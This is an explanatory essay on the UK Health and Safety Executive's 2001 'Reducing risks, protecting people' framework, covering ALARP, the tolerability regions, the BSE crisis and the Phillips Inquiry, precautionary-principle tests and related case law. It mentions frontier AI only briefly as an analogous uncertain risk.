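# Scientific uncertainty and precaution in the HSE's Reducing Risks, Protecting People, and its application to frontier AI

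## What the document is and how HSE judges risk

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), usually shortened to R2P2, explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) decides how strictly to control a hazard. HSE is Great Britain's independent regulator for work-related health and safety. In 2001 its remit ranged from farms and building sites to chemical works and nuclear power stations, and covered both workers and members of the public endangered by work activities. Part of R2P2 deals with hazards that scientists understand poorly, where nobody can say with confidence how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, poses a similar problem. Some of the harms people fear from it have never happened, so there is no accident record from which to estimate how likely they are.

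### The 1974 Act and the test of reasonable practicability

HSE's powers come from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which grew out of a review led by Lord Robens. His committee concluded that adding more regulations and inspectors would not make work safe, and that primary responsibility should lie with the people who create risks and the people who work with them. The Act therefore places broad duties on employers, the self-employed, manufacturers and others, all of whom HSE calls duty holders, and gives them considerable freedom in how they meet those duties. When R2P2 was published, HSE shared the administration of the Act with the Health and Safety Commission. The Commission proposed new laws and standards, while HSE advised it and did most of the enforcing.

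Many of the duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", because nobody can guarantee absolute safety and the law should not impose duties that nobody can fulfil. Risk specialists more often use the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

The phrase takes its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. An employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

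The duty holder is therefore presumed to have to adopt the measure, even if its cost is somewhat larger than its benefit. How much larger the cost must be to excuse the duty holder is harder to settle. HSE gives its staff two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, and spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Most real decisions fall between these, and HSE tells its staff that no simple formula settles them.

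HSE weighs risks, which it distinguishes from hazards. A hazard is the potential of something to cause harm through its own properties. A risk is the chance that the hazard will adversely affect someone or something of value in a specified way. Water on a staircase is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on things like how many people use the stairs. Where HSE draws the line is partly a matter of convenience. For example, it prefers to treat the storage of a flammable liquid as the hazard, although one could argue that the liquid is the true hazard and its storage only a circumstance. Starting from the storage points directly to things a manager can do, such as keeping less of the liquid, replacing it with something safer or building a better tank.

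A 1993 Court of Appeal ruling made the distinction between hazard and risk matter less. In a case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the court held that "risks" in section 3 of the Act, which covers the public, means the possibility of danger, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone was in actual danger. HSE concluded that anything that presents a possibility of danger counts as a hazard that someone has to address, although it expects duty holders to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. It also concluded that it may look at the consequences alone where they are particularly serious or where knowledge of the likelihood is very uncertain.

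### From nuclear power stations to every workplace

The framework in R2P2 began with nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk from nuclear power stations that workers and the public should have to tolerate. He thought that the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. Until then, according to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), people had tended to leave the size of industrial risks to experts, some of whom openly held that most of the public only wanted to believe there was no risk at all.

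HSE produced a first version of that paper in February 1988 and invited comment. An inquiry into another nuclear station, at Hinkley Point, then examined it closely and largely accepted it as clear and accurate, and the 1992 edition incorporated the results. The paper set out three tests for an industrial risk. The regulator asks whether the risk is so great, or the outcome so unacceptable, that society must refuse it; whether it is already so small that no further precaution is necessary; and, if it lies between, whether the operator has brought it as low as reasonably practicable. By 1992 HSE was increasingly applying this thinking to other major industrial risks, but did not assume that the same numerical limits would suit them all.

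HSE proposed the extension to all work hazards in a discussion document, *Reducing risks, protecting people* (1999), which drew more than 150 responses. Public concern over BSE (a cattle disease), railway safety and food had meanwhile strengthened demands that regulators explain themselves. HSE reported that most respondents were favourable and that none identified an area where the proposed criteria would create difficulties. However, some had read the draft as instructions to employers, and there was a perception that HSE was moving away from basing its decisions on risk. The final text, which HSE issued in December 2001, addresses both points by separating the regulator's job from the employer's more clearly and saying more about risk assessment and good practice.

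### The three regions

HSE draws the framework as a triangle in which risk rises from bottom to top. The vertical scale combines the risk to an individual with "societal concerns", meaning worries about hazards that could provoke a social and political response if they occurred.

The unacceptable region is at the top. HSE would rule out an activity there whatever its benefits, unless the activity can be modified to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The broadly acceptable region is at the bottom, where risks are comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further reductions there, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies. The tolerable region lies between the two. Tolerating a risk, in the sense HSE has used since the nuclear papers, means living with it for the sake of some benefit,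 confident that someone is controlling it properly. It does not mean that everybody would agree to run the risk. A tolerable risk must also be properly assessed on the best available evidence or advice, reduced as low as reasonably practicable, and reviewed periodically in case knowledge or technology has changed.

HSE divides risk into three regions because it found that none of three simpler criteria used by regulators was adequate by itself. An equity criterion gives every person a right to a certain level of protection, but in practice it can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. A utility criterion compares the costs of a measure with its benefits but sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify exposing someone to any risk. A technology criterion demands state-of-the-art controls everywhere, which would require furniture workshops to be as clean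 as medicines factories. The framework combines all three criteria, with equity governing the top of the triangle, utility predominating below it, and technology playing a supporting part throughout.

*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a later HSE circular for inspectors of major chemical sites (since withdrawn), illustrates how this worked in practice. If the risk to an individual was in the top region, the operator had to act almost regardless of cost. In the bottom region, it could be enough to show that the site followed relevant, up-to-date codes and standards. In the middle region, the operator had to make a case specific to the site, explaining what more it could do to reduce the risks and why it had not done so.

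### The individual risk limits, and why they rarely bite

HSE puts numbers on the boundaries only for the risk of death. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, which HSE describes as the most that any substantial category of workers could just tolerate for a large part of a working life. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who have not chosen the risk and bear it for the benefit of society at large. The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is 1 in a million a year for both groups.

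HSE defends the lowest figure, 1 in a million a year, by comparing it with the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. The extra risk increases that average by one ten-thousandth. Many everyday activities, such as using gas and electricity or travelling by air, carry at least as much risk. HSE says all these figures are guidelines to be used with common sense, not benchmarks that every activity must meet in all circumstances.

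HSE also concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", for two reasons. First, a hazard that exposes individuals to so high a risk nearly always raises societal concerns too, and these often play a far greater role in deciding whether the risk is unacceptable. Second, the limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. The table lists the limits beside death rates that HSE published with them; the industry figures are for workers in 1999/2000.

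| Annual risk of death | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public |
| 1 in 12,984 | Agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (not sea fishing) |
| 1 in 14,564 | Mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas |
| 1 in 21,438 | Construction |
| 1 in 388,565 | Services |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Boundary of the broadly acceptable region |
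| 1 in 1,510,000 | Public, from gas incidents, 1994/95 to 1998/99 |

Even in the most dangerous of these industries, the risk was about one-thirteenth of the workers' limit. These are averages over whole sectors, so a small crew doing the most dangerous jobs could be much closer to the limit. Recent figures are also far below it. HSE counted 126 work-related deaths in 2025/26, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Great Britain remains among safest places to work*. That would equal the limit of 1 in 1,000 in a workforce of 126,000, but Great Britain has tens of millions of workers.

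The average risk from gas across the population, shown in the last row of the table, was already below the broadly acceptable boundary. HSE still took firm enforcement action and ran publicity campaigns, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk than the average suggested. Few activities come near the upper limits, so most of the practical argument is about whether a tolerable risk is already as low as reasonably practicable.

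### Six stages, with good practice first

HSE divides its own decision-making into six stages:

1. Decide whether the issue is one for HSE and the Commission at all.
2. Define the issue and characterise the risk.
3. Examine the options and their merits.
4. Adopt a decision, if possible one that the interested parties support.
5. Implement it.
6. Evaluate the results and revise the decision if necessary.

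HSE does not always follow the stages in order. It returns to earlier ones as it learns more, and it may skip some when it has to act quickly or when an earlier decision already supplies the answer.

HSE's assessment of Pinner Fair is a small example of most of the stages. The fair brings about 50,000 people a year into a few central streets of a north-west London suburb, among rides that have grown larger and more complex. In 1993 HSE watched the showmen set up, run and dismantle the fair, compared what it saw with codes of practice and similar events, and considered the views of residents, the local authority and the police. It then ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", without needing to calculate a probability of death. The local authority, the emergency services and the showmen's guild discussed the findings and adopted a series of measures. When HSE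 returned in 1994, it found significant improvements.

For most hazards, HSE starts by asking whether the duty holder follows relevant good practice, which it expects as a minimum "irrespective of specific risk estimates". Good practice here means only the standards that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. They may come from legislation, from Approved Codes of Practice (guidance with special legal standing) and government guidance, or from standards bodies and trade federations. A few employers who go further do not raise the standard for everyone else.

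HSE puts good practice ahead of calculation for several reasons. It assumes that cost and risk were balanced when the practice was formally adopted, so each site need not balance them again. Good practice is also harder for employers to dispute. If it requires a guard on a machine, an employer cannot remove the guard by arguing that people use the machine so briefly that the risk is small. Calculated risks can also be unreliable. An analyst who estimates the chance of an accident from past records has to choose which accidents to count and over what period. Too small a sample can mislead, while too wide a sample includes accidents that developed differently. HSE values quantitative risk assessment for revealing a plant's weak points, but warns that using its numerical results alone can lead to inadequate levels of safety.

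The method works only if somebody has already worked out what good practice is. HSE acknowledges that there may be no good practice for hazards that are new or not well studied, and that existing practice sometimes turns out to be inadequate. Duty holders must then follow whatever good practice does apply, ask what more they could do, and compare the remaining risk with the sacrifice that further measures would require, working from first principles. HSE's example is new technology. Good practice can also go out of date, and one purpose of the sixth stage is to catch this.

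### The regulator's reasoning and the duty holder's

HSE states near the start of R2P2 that the document's central purpose is to make HSE's own decision-making transparent, and that it is not guidance for duty holders, who have other documents for that. HSE also warned on a former web page, *Expert guidance on risk management*, that R2P2 was not a guide to making a risk assessment.

An employer's risk assessment is narrower in scope than HSE's. It covers only the conduct of the employer's own undertaking, and usually concentrates on the prospect of harm to individuals and on what good practice requires for compliance with the law. It includes harm to society only as far as regulations or guidance have spelled out how. HSE's assessments come much earlier. They cover societal concerns as well as individual risks, may include a proposed rule's effect on society at large, and must go deep enough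 to develop the standards that later become good practice. So HSE has, at least in principle, already done the calculation that an employer is spared, and an employer who follows the standard is relying on it.

HSE does not, for example, expect a railway operator who wants to raise fares to consider that this might push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous than trains, because the operator controls only one of the many things that decide how people travel. That issue is for the government, not HSE. Similarly, when HSE considers a safety investment on the railways, it cannot ask whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service.

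In practice the two roles were not fully separate. Many duty holders told HSE during the consultation that they would like to copy its approach, and HSE welcomed this so long as they allowed for their different position. The withdrawn circular shows that inspectors could compare the individual risks in a major chemical site's safety report directly with the limits in R2P2, so operators of those sites had good reason to read R2P2.

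### The 2004 evaluation and the document's status today

HSE published an evaluation of R2P2 three years after the document came out. *Evaluation of Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (Rick, 2004) examined how widely R2P2 had reached the people and organisations HSE deals with, and whether it made HSE's activities transparent and opened its decisions to scrutiny. According to HSE, the research began with a telephone screening survey to measure reach, followed by in-depth interviews and focus groups. Rick found that R2P2 met its objectives for most readers but served some groups better than others, and recommended presenting the content in several forms and promoting it more widely. These findings concern communication, and the study was not designed to test whether the framework led HSE to better decisions.

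R2P2 is now archived but has kept its standing. HSE's page for inspectors, updated on 30 June 2025, directs readers to the National Archives for the 2001 text. At the time of that update, HSE was reviewing the ALARP guidelines it had issued to inspectors in 2001 and lightly updated in 2003, and preparing to republish the tolerability framework as web pages. It said it did not intend to change the principles.

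## The BSE crisis and the Phillips Inquiry

HSE's preface to R2P2 names bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) first among the public worries that had intensified calls for openness about how officials regulate risk. BSE is a fatal cattle disease that leaves tiny holes in the brain. Related diseases include scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people. Most scientists think that misfolded proteins called prions cause all of them. An infected animal or person can go for years without symptoms, and there is no cure. Ordinary CJD mostly kills people in their sixties or older. Variant CJD, which doctors first described in 1996, is the human form of BSE, and most of its victims were much younger. They probably caught it from beef products containing infected brain or spinal cord.

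The United Kingdom has reported more than 180,000 cases of BSE in cattle to the World Organisation for Animal Health, including 37,280 in 1992, the worst year. The national CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh has counted 178 British deaths from variant CJD, with a peak of 28 in 2000. In 2000 nobody knew the total would stay so low. That August, Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that the deaths so far were consistent with as many as 136,000 eventual cases.

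### From the first cases to the feed ban

The first known cases of BSE date from the mid-1980s, and government pathologists identified it as a new disease in November 1986. In the first half of 1987 the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) restricted what its scientists could tell outsiders. The public inquiry into the crisis later criticised this policy (Phillips, Bridgeman and Ferguson-Smith, 2000). By the end of 1987 the ministry's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had concluded that the likely cause was meat and bone meal, a protein supplement made from slaughterhouse waste and fed to cattle.

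The agriculture minister Nick Brown told the Commons that ministers knew from 24 February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about a link between BSE and human health (Hansard, 2001). Ministers did not share those worries with the public, but they consulted the Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, who advised them to bring in outside experts. The resulting working party, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, first met in June 1988.

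Until that summer a farmer could legally send a cow with BSE to be slaughtered for food. The working party immediately advised the Government to destroy such animals, and compulsory slaughter began in August. MAFF had meanwhile banned feeding ruminant protein to cattle and other ruminants from 18 July. The ban eventually ended the epidemic, but more slowly than officials expected. Mills went on using meat and bone meal in pig and poultry feed, and traces of it contaminated cattle feed made on the same equipment. Officials had assumed that a cow would have to eat a substantial amount to become infected, but a later experiment showed that a single gram of infected brain could be enough. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban developed the disease.

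### What the Southwood report assumed

Southwood's group delivered its report to ministers in February 1989. According to a written answer by the agriculture minister, John MacGregor (Hansard, 1989), its main conclusion was that the risk of transmission to humans "appears remote", so BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. One reason was that scrapie had been present in British sheep for over 200 years without any evidence that people caught it. Another was that cattle were likely to be a "dead end host", meaning an animal that catches a disease but does not pass it on.

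The comparison with scrapie was reasonable evidence, but it depended on two assumptions. BSE had to be scrapie that had crossed into cattle, and it had to have remained harmless to people. If BSE had a different origin, or if the agent had changed in cattle, two centuries of people eating mutton without harm was not evidence that beef was safe. Phillips and colleagues concluded that BSE probably did not come from scrapie.

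MAFF could have started testing these assumptions straight away. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a review of slow official responses to hazards, gives the dates when the research began. The ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass BSE to their calves. Scientists began testing this only in 1989, and eventually found that cows did pass it on. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie from sheep started only in 1996, ten years after BSE was identified. The working party had forecast between 17,000 and 20,000 cattle cases in total, but at the peak there were about that many every six months.

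The experts warned that if their assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". MacGregor's summary kept the warning but dropped the word "extremely", and Hansard has the same weaker wording in the answer given to the House of Lords. The larger problem was that people soon stopped repeating the warning but kept using the word "remote". Phillips and colleagues found that officials and ministers went on citing the report as if it had established a scientific certainty, when it had offered only a provisional opinion.

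"Remote" also covered several routes of infection that differed in likelihood. In July 1989 Southwood wrote privately to a fellow expert about vaccines and other injected medicines that contained serum from British cattle. According to Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998), the Inquiry heard that he thought the risk of transmission by that route "moderately high". An injection bypasses the digestive system, so he could consistently have worried about serum while thinking beef fairly safe. But someone who read only the ministers' summary would not have known that he saw this difference.

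Southwood also told the Inquiry that he had been under pressure over money. He said that before the group began work, Sir Derek Andrews, MAFF's most senior official, had said he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this, saying there was no record of anything that could be interpreted that way, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). The Government acted on the group's recommendations, including some that cost money, so it is hard to tell how much the conversation mattered, even if Southwood remembered it correctly.

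### Public reassurance and weak enforcement

On 16 February 1989, just as ministers received the Southwood report, a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1989) stated that there was "no evidence" that people could catch BSE. This was accurate but meant little, because a disease with an incubation period of many years would have produced no human cases by 1989 whether or not it was spreading to people. Nobody was looking very hard for evidence either, and no survey was ever done of how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food chain. The European Environment Agency calls the episode a classic example of reading "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm".

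The Government nevertheless went further than its advisers on one point. Southwood's group had recommended keeping certain cattle offal out of baby food. In June 1989 MacGregor announced a ban on the offal most likely to carry the infection, including brain and spinal cord, in all human food. In his written answer of 13 June (Hansard, 1989), he used the phrase "extreme prudence" and repeated that the working party regarded the risk to humans as remote. The ban took effect in England and Wales that November. It was probably the most valuable protection consumers got, although the Government had presented it as hardly necessary.

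In May 1990 vets reported a similar brain disease in a domestic cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so this was a sign that BSE might infect species that scrapie did not. MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, responded to the alarm by offering his young daughter a beefburger in front of the press, and Acheson said publicly that everyone could eat beef safely.

The safety of beef depended on how carefully people in slaughterhouses and feed mills carried out the controls, and each control had a weakness.

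| In force | Control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Ban on ruminant protein in feed for cattle and sheep | Mills contaminated cattle feed with ingredients meant for pigs and poultry |
| August 1988 | Slaughter and destruction of cattle with symptoms | Infected cattle without symptoms still entered the food chain |
| November 1989 | Ban on high-risk offal in human food | Some slaughterhouses left pieces of spinal cord on carcasses |
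| September 1990 | Ban on the same offal in all animal feed | Poor separation and record-keeping let some of it through |
| December 1995 | Ban on meat stripped by machine from cattle backbones | Came six years after the offal ban |

The backbone is an example of how the weaknesses combined. Manufacturers used machines to recover scraps of meat from the bones for use in cheap processed foods. If a slaughterhouse worker had not removed all the spinal cord, some of it could end up in the food. The offal ban therefore depended on how carefully workers removed the cord, and inspections in 1995 found that they were often careless.

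By then the surveillance unit, which the Government had set up in 1990 after Southwood advised watching for changes in CJD, was seeing an unusual pattern in young patients. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that ten people under 42 had developed a previously unrecognised form of CJD. The Government's advisory committee thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef.

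### What the Inquiry found

Lord Phillips and his two colleagues had to judge whether the official response up to 20 March 1996 was adequate, given what was known at the time. They published their report in 16 volumes in October 2000. They found that the Government's measures were sensible, that most of the people who responded to BSE deserved credit, and that MAFF had not set out to favour farmers over consumers. But they also found that the measures were not always timely, and that officials did not always think through how the measures would work in practice.

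The Inquiry explained this more by psychology than by science. Officials accepted in principle that BSE might kill people, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", Phillips and colleagues wrote, as quoted by The Independent. The same belief led the Government to reassure the public and weakened the enforcement of its own precautions. An inspector or slaughterhouse worker who had heard repeatedly that beef was safe had little reason to think that a few centimetres of spinal cord could kill someone. Brown, opening the Commons debate on the report, also stressed the finding that the political desire for a "culture of deregulation" had made enforcement worse, though he was a Labour minister describing a Conservative government's record.

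The Inquiry's most direct statement on precaution was that "Uncertainty can justify action". It recommended that when a new disease might affect human health, the government should act to prevent its spread without waiting for proof. According to the Health Foundation, it also called for reasonable precautions even where harm to people appears unlikely. This is close to HSE's ALARP rule, under which low probability alone does not justify omitting a precaution.

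The gross disproportion rule would have supported keeping cattle offal out of much more than baby food. Brain and spinal cord had little commercial value and tens of millions of people ate beef, so it would have been hard to argue that the cost of removing these tissues was grossly disproportionate to even a small chance of spreading a fatal disease. The ban on machine-recovered meat from backbones is a harder case, since the industry would have lost a saleable product. A standard of "reasonable precautions" does not settle how much cost is too much, whereas the gross disproportion rule at least requires whoever wants to omit a precaution to justify doing so.

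Departments caused some of the delay by taking a long time to consult each other and to turn agreed policies into working rules. The slow process of appointing expert committees also held up measures in the early years, as Just Food reported, and caused misunderstandings. Phillips and colleagues thought the Government had sometimes asked outside scientists for decisions it could have made faster and better itself. Scientists can estimate how likely people are to catch a cattle disease, but ministers should decide whether that estimate justifies banning a cheap ingredient, because they answer for the cost and for the lives at risk.

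The Inquiry also concluded that an advisory committee should not "water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming the public, which it found had happened repeatedly. Ministers then made the problem worse by treating cautious public wording as if it were the experts' full opinion. The Inquiry accepted that the Government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed what they said about beef, but it still judged the campaign of reassurance to be a mistake. When the announcement came in March 1996, people felt betrayed and became less willing to believe official statements about other risks.

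### How much is hindsight?

Officials have a good case on some of these points. In 1988 nobody could have known that BSE would infect people, and the best comparison suggested that it would not. MAFF identified the likely cause within about a year of recognising the disease and banned the feed about seven months later. On offal, ministers did more than their scientists asked. Beef farming also supported tens of thousands of families, and an unjustified panic could have ruined many of them.

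It is also uncertain how many deaths better enforcement would have prevented. In 1996 the advisory committee pointed to exposure before the offal ban as the explanation, and much of that exposure took place before anyone had recognised BSE. Southwood wrote in *'Too secret...too late'* that we may never be certain whether even one death resulted from the failure to apply the regulations rigorously after 1989. He was nevertheless harsher on MAFF than the Inquiry was. He thought the ministry had been too optimistic, too secretive and too ready to go easy on industry, and had read scientific advice too favourably.

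Some of the criticism does not depend on hindsight, however. The European Environment Agency distinguishes "societal ignorance", where nobody has the relevant knowledge, from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. In 1988 nobody knew where BSE came from or that it could infect humans, so it would be unfair to blame officials for not knowing. But they did know that diseases of this kind take years to appear, they had Southwood's written warning about the consequences of being wrong, and they could have commissioned the missing experiments at any time. A reasonable person in 1989 could have thought human infection unlikely and still insisted on clean removal of the spinal cord.

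### The Government's response

Some institutional reform, including the opening of the Food Standards Agency in April 2000, came before the Inquiry reported. The agency gave food safety a regulator separate from the ministry that promoted farming. The Government published an interim response to the Inquiry in February 2001 and a full one, Cm 5263, that September. It accepted the main lessons about openness and the handling of uncertainty. In December the Office of Science and Technology issued a code of practice for scientific advisory committees, which dealt with the kind of confusion over roles that had surrounded Southwood's group.

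Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, the Cambridge pathologist who had sat on the Inquiry with Phillips and June Bridgeman, doubted that much had changed. Foot and mouth disease broke out in British livestock in February 2001, and he thought those in charge of the response had overlooked the Inquiry's recommendations. In September he told a science festival in Glasgow, as Just Food reported, that the Inquiry's report was in danger of becoming a "£26m doorstop" because it was too long for people to read.

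### How far BSE shaped R2P2

HSE wrote only that events since its 1999 discussion document, including public concern over BSE, had "reinforced the need" to publish its decision-making process. It credited the people who answered the consultation for the changes it made to the text. Most of those changes, such as the clearer statement that R2P2 was not guidance for employers, have no obvious connection with BSE.

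The dates rule out a larger role for the Phillips Inquiry. HSE published the first version of its nuclear framework in February 1988, the same month that officials raised their concerns about BSE with ministers. The interdepartmental work on precaution that produced guidance in 2002 had its remit by December 1998, and the discussion document appeared in May 1999. The inquiry reported 17 months later. HSE could have used its findings in the final text, issued more than a year after the inquiry reported, but the three regions, the numerical limits and the ALARP test were already in place.

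The crisis itself is harder to rule out as an influence, because the March 1996 announcement came before both the interdepartmental remit and the discussion document. The crisis very likely made ministers and regulators keener to explain how they dealt with uncertain risks. But HSE already had a reason to be open, because Layfield had recommended that it publish guidelines in 1986, the year pathologists identified BSE. BSE strengthened the case for publishing HSE's reasoning, but there is little sign that it changed the tests HSE used.

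## When precaution applies

The Phillips Inquiry concluded that uncertainty can justify action. But almost every risk assessment contains some uncertainty, so a regulator still has to decide how much uncertainty, and what kind, is enough. R2P2 distinguishes the ways knowledge can fall short and sets a test for invoking the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventive action against serious harm.

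### Three kinds of uncertainty, and ignorance

HSE uses "uncertainty" for a state of knowledge in which people have identified the factors that matter but cannot precisely describe the harmful effects or how likely they are. It distinguishes three kinds.

Knowledge uncertainty arises when data are sparse or contain random errors. If a type of accident has happened only twice, for example, the true accident rate could lie anywhere in a wide range, which statisticians can express with confidence limits. Analysts can also use sensitivity analysis, varying each input to see how much the final estimate changes. The inputs that change it most are the ones most worth researching. HSE sees further research and action as the only feasible way to deal with this kind of uncertainty, although the research may be impossible or too expensive. It also points out that learning about a risk does not reduce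 it. Frequent inspections let an engineer estimate a component's chance of failure more precisely, but that chance stays the same until somebody repairs the component.

Modelling uncertainty concerns whether the analyst has described the process correctly. HSE's example is a crack in the wall of a pressure vessel. An engineer might assume that the crack's growth rate depends on the material and the stresses the vessel has undergone, and then calculate when and how the vessel will fail. The result affects the choice of material and how closely the operator should monitor the vessel. If the engineer has left out an important factor, measuring the others better will not correct the mistake. The main safeguards are peer review and openness to rival hypotheses. Where nobody can test the rivals, HSE relies on expert judgement, and confidence in the answer depends on how HSE chose the experts and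 dealt with their biases.

The third kind is limited predictability. In some systems, such as the weather, a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so even a correct model can predict only so far ahead. HSE gives no example of this kind and offers no remedy for it.

HSE treats ignorance separately from uncertainty, as a lack of awareness of factors that influence the issue. An uncertain analyst knows what could go wrong but cannot quantify it, while an ignorant analyst is unaware of something that could go wrong. Whether cows passed BSE to their calves was a matter of uncertainty, because officials knew the question. The existence of the disease was a matter of ignorance until the mid-1980s.

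More data on the listed hazards will not reveal one that is missing from the list, so HSE involves more people. It consults a wide range of disciplines and communities of interest, and tries to share its thinking early enough for others to suggest alternatives. In 2001 it spent about a quarter of its resources on gathering sound information about risk, and its research programme could fund ideas from outside its own plans.

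### The two-part test

HSE's policy is to invoke the precautionary principle where two conditions hold:

1. There is good reason, based on empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote.
2. The information on consequences and likelihood is so uncertain that nobody can evaluate the conjectured outcomes confidently enough to continue with the risk assessment.

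The first condition excludes unsupported fears, and the second excludes hazards that ordinary risk assessment can handle. The first can be met before anyone has been hurt. HSE accepts as good reason an analogy with activities, products or situations known to carry a substantial risk. It also accepts a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm might occur, which other scientists should review where necessary. Once both conditions hold, HSE continues the assessment by assuming credible scenarios in place of the missing facts.

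ILGRA's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002) contains almost the same test. ILGRA, the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment, worked to make risk assessment consistent across government and had its secretariat at HSE. Its test refers to "harmful effects" where HSE's says "serious harm", and covers animals, plants and the environment as well as people. A minor harm might therefore meet the first condition but still justify very little action, because ILGRA tells departments to judge the effects by their severity, irreversibility and extent, among other things, and to keep any action proportionate.

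ILGRA also made the second condition more practical. The condition is met when the best scientific advice available in time for the decision is not good enough to inform it. If research could settle a question in ten years but ministers have to decide next month, the question counts as uncertain.

In 2020 the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinises the evidence behind the government's regulatory proposals, published a note on how it would examine departments that invoke the precautionary principle. The note sets out four stages: the evidence for harm, whether the harm would be severe or irreversible enough to warrant action, whether the uncertainty prevents an assessment, and the plans for review. It does not change ILGRA's policy, but it ranks the kinds of good reason that ILGRA had only listed.

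| | HSE (2001) | ILGRA (2002) | RPC (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious harm | Harmful effects on human, animal or plant health, or the environment | As ILGRA, with evidence of numbers affected, severity and irreversibility |
| Good reason | Evidence, analogy or a sound theory | The same three | The same three, ranked: recorded harm, then analogous harm, then theory |
| Uncertainty | Too great to continue the risk assessment | Too great to inform the decision in the time available | Unlikely to be resolved before it is too late to intervene effectively |

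The RPC worried that careless readers could use the two conditions to support any intervention where there was little evidence of a problem. It therefore does not accept weak evidence as enough by itself, and expects departments to make every effort to reduce the uncertainty first. Otherwise a department could neglect the research and then cite the resulting uncertainty as its reason to regulate. An opponent of regulation could also abuse the demand for research, because there is nearly always one more study to suggest. ILGRA wrote that the principle was meant to avoid "paralysis by analysis", so the RPC's proviso about acting before it is too late is important. The RPC can comment on a department's use of the principle, but does not give a proposal a failing "red" rating on that ground.

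BSE shows how much the ranking could matter. By early 1989 it would probably have passed HSE's test. The Southwood report called the risk to humans remote, but HSE's wording allows for a remote likelihood. People were already known to suffer from a related disease, CJD, and eating infected tissue was a plausible route. Under the RPC's ranking the case would have looked weaker. No human cases had been recorded, and the analogy with scrapie suggested that people were not at risk. Officials would have had to rely on theory, the lowest of the three grades, at least until a domestic cat fell ill in 1990. The RPC allows departments to rely on theory in a highly novel area, but with a disease that takes years to appear, a department that required higher-grade evidence before acting could wait too long.

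### The Science Museum case

Some people had challenged HSE for concentrating on the consequences of a hazard, perhaps because the 1974 Act refers to "risks" and never to "hazards". HSE relied on the ruling in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* to answer them.

The case began after national museums lost the Crown immunity that had shielded them from prosecution. In November 1989 the arts minister, Richard Luce, told the Commons that the museum faced charges after an inspection of its water cooling plant (Hansard). Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers. Nobody had caught the disease, and the trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown actual risk to the public.

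On 9 March 1993 the Court of Appeal rejected this argument and upheld the Crown Court's decision, as XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports. Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that reading "risks" as the possibility of danger fitted the word's ordinary meaning and the Act's preventive aim. He said that requiring actual danger would make the law harder to enforce and result in a "substantial emasculation" of a central part of it.

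HSE uses the ruling to justify concentrating on consequences. It also concludes from the ruling that it can decide how far to control a hazard before anyone is exposed to it. HSE reads "risk" the same way in other sections of the Act, although the court was interpreting only section 3.

The ruling supports action under scientific uncertainty less strongly than this suggests. Scientists already knew what the bacteria could do and that cooling towers could spread them. The doubt was whether bacteria from these particular towers had endangered anyone, so the court did not have to decide what to do about a hazard whose existence was a conjecture.

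Later judgments set limits on what counts as a risk. In *R v Porter* (2008) the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose three-year-old pupil had jumped from playground steps, hurt his head and later died. According to Estates Gazette, the prosecution had to prove a real risk "as opposed to a fanciful or hypothetical risk". Later that year the House of Lords held in *R v Chargot* that the Act does not cover trivial or fanciful risks. In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), where an electric gate had crushed a nine-year-old boy, the Court of Appeal decided that the prosecution did not have to prove that the risk was foreseeable, only that it was more than trivial or fanciful.

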